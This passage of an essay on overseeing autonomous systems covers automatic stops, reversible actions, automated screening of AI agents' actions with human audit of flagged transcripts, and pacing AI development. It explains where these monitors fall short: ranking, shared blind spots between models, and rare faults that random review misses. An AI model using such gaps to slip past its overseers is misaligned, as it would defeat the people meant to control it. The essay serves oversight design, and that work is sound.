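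An automatic stop helps only where the machine can stop safely. A router can stop transmitting with little harm, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a robotaxi that halts in traffic may block an ambulance. The threshold for stopping also matters, because staff who have to restart a machine after every false stop will be tempted to raise the threshold or disable the stop. Where stopping is safe, it lets people investigate without the problem getting worse. US stock exchanges, for example, pause all trading for 15 minutes after the S&P 500 falls 7%.

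### Keeping a way back

Making actions reversible lengthens the time budget, so the operator doesn't have to respond faster. For example, when an agent deletes a folder, the software can keep a recoverable copy for a week. A developer who looks once a day then has about seven chances to notice the loss and restore the folder. Without the copy, the developer may have less than a second to stop the deletion.

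Software teams already have agents submit proposed changes for approval instead of altering the program that customers use. Vorwerck describes a Nuro engineer, Kai Zhou, who started an agent at 10 pm and found three proposed changes in the morning. Nobody needed to watch the agent overnight as long as it could affect only a private copy of the program.

Some actions cannot be undone. Nobody can make a recipient forget a confidential email, and one party cannot reverse a completed trade alone. Knight's trades moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, and other investors bought and sold at those prices. A reversible change also becomes harder to undo as other work builds on it. If ten later changes depend on a faulty one, the developer has to repair or remove all eleven. Someone therefore still has to check the system's actions while they can be undone, and the ease of undoing them can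 be an excuse to delay that check.

### Automated checks with human audit

Automated checks can keep up with an autonomous system, while people examine a small share of the cases. Anthropic uses two checks on its internal agents. One screens every action before it happens and blocked about one in 47,000 in August 2026. The other examines finished work. IT之家 reports that it flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review the around 50 with the highest priority. If each transcript takes half an hour to read, those 50 take 25 hours a week, and reading all the flagged transcripts would require 1,250 full-time reviewers.

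This arrangement depends heavily on the ranking. If only 1% of the flagged transcripts showed serious misbehaviour, there would be 1,000 such cases a week, and people would see at most 50 of them. They would also learn nothing about the transcripts that the check didn't flag. A second AI model may miss the same things as the first, particularly if the same company trained both.

Auditors can partly correct for this by also reading transcripts chosen at random. But by the rule used for planted faults, ruling out a problem that occurs in one transcript in 5,000 would take about 15,000 clean transcripts. Random reading therefore finds common failures, but planted faults are a better test for rare ones. Counting what the check blocks can't replace either method. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of session transcripts included a refusal by the classifier, which Vorwerck presents as evidence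 that the classifier is useful. The figure doesn't show how many of the refusals were correct or what the classifier let through.

Outside auditors also need access to a company's internal systems and data. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, which would let them look for failures the company had missed. METR's experience shows that the public may still have to trust the auditor's conclusion without seeing the evidence.

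### Going slower, or not automating

Slowing a machine limits how much harm it can do before someone responds. At a hundredth of its speed, Knight's fault would have cost about $4.6 million in 45 minutes. But a slower machine with the same error rate per action will make just as many mistakes by the end of the job. The delay protects people only if someone uses it to check the machine's work, or if the machine has to wait for evidence that the last step went well.

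Some AI companies are considering this second kind of delay for AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers set common limits on how capable their models may become, and pass each limit only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, supports developing shared measures but sees problems with Pachocki's main measure, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training. The later training teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss can differ greatly in what they do. IFP, a US think tank, proposes thresholds for specific risky activities in automated AI research. A company that exceeded a threshold would have an incentive to move resources into safety work or new applications.

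A company that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors, so Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for leading developers to coordinate, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. Coordination requires each developer to verify what the others are doing, and Anthropic suggests that computing power is one of the easier things to verify.

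Leaving a task to people makes sense when mistakes are very costly and automation saves little time. Suppose an agent could make 1,000 changes a year to a company's production systems and save five minutes on each, or about 83 hours. If one in 10,000 of the agent's unsupervised changes caused a million-dollar failure, compared with one in 20,000 of an engineer's, using the agent would add an expected $50,000 a year in losses, or $600 for every hour saved. If the agent failed less often than the engineer, the same calculation would favour automating, so the company needs failure rates for both.

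Engineers who otherwise rely on automated checks make exceptions of this kind. Vorwerck reports that an engineer at Gusto approves each of the agent's actions by hand when working on production infrastructure. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health has configured the check so that it doesn't approve Slack messages or emails to other people. The drawback is that people have to do the work, and they make mistakes and cause delays of their own. They also need to recognise a sensitive task before handing it over.

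### Strengthen the overseer or change the job?

Mitchell and colleagues want to keep people involved while an agent is running, with pauses for thought, clearer displays, training and rotation. They want this partly to protect skills and partly because agents are meant to handle situations that nobody specified, so no one can list every failure beforehand. Testing long sequences of actions thoroughly is also too expensive for most organisations that use agents. They add that reviewing only the finished output misses some kinds of error. If they are right, rules and audits will leave gaps that only someone following the work can fill.

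Supporters of automated checks answer that the people following the work have become the bottleneck. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code now runs nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. Developers can use that time to run several sessions at once, which raises fan-out, or to set limits and examine results. But an agent that runs longer is also more likely to meet a situation its instructions don't cover. If the chance of that was 2% in the old interval and the agent works at the same pace, the chance in the new interval is about 17%.

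The two sides disagree mainly about whether people can foresee the important failures, and the answer differs from one action to another. Training could not have let Knight's staff follow 1,500 trades a second, but a limit on the total would have worked even if nobody understood the fault. The rover's drivers had hours to study a plan, and they had ground-level pictures that the plan's author had never seen. Strengthening the reviewer is worthwhile in cases like the rover's, and it could also help with Claude Code's plans, which users read before the work starts. For commands that take effect in a fraction of a second, it is better to work on limits and ways to undo the commands.

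People who write rules and carry out audits still need skill, however. Knight had auditors and written procedures. Before the market access rule took effect, Knight's compliance department worked with business and technology staff to list its existing controls and confirm that they functioned. They concluded that Knight complied with the rule, but they didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Later reviews had the same gap, and staff disagreed about whether some procedures required them to evaluate a control or just note that it existed.

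Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate real price quotes and the company lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but didn't ask whether other systems could send erroneous orders. Recognising that the router could do so would have taken someone who knew how it worked and had the time and authority to ask what could go wrong with it. An organisation that moves its operators into rule-setting has to keep some of them familiar enough with how the system works to ask such questions. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* describes one way to do this. After a drive, the rover's planners study a reconstruction that shows why the rover chose one path over the others, and they can use what they learn when they set its next limits.
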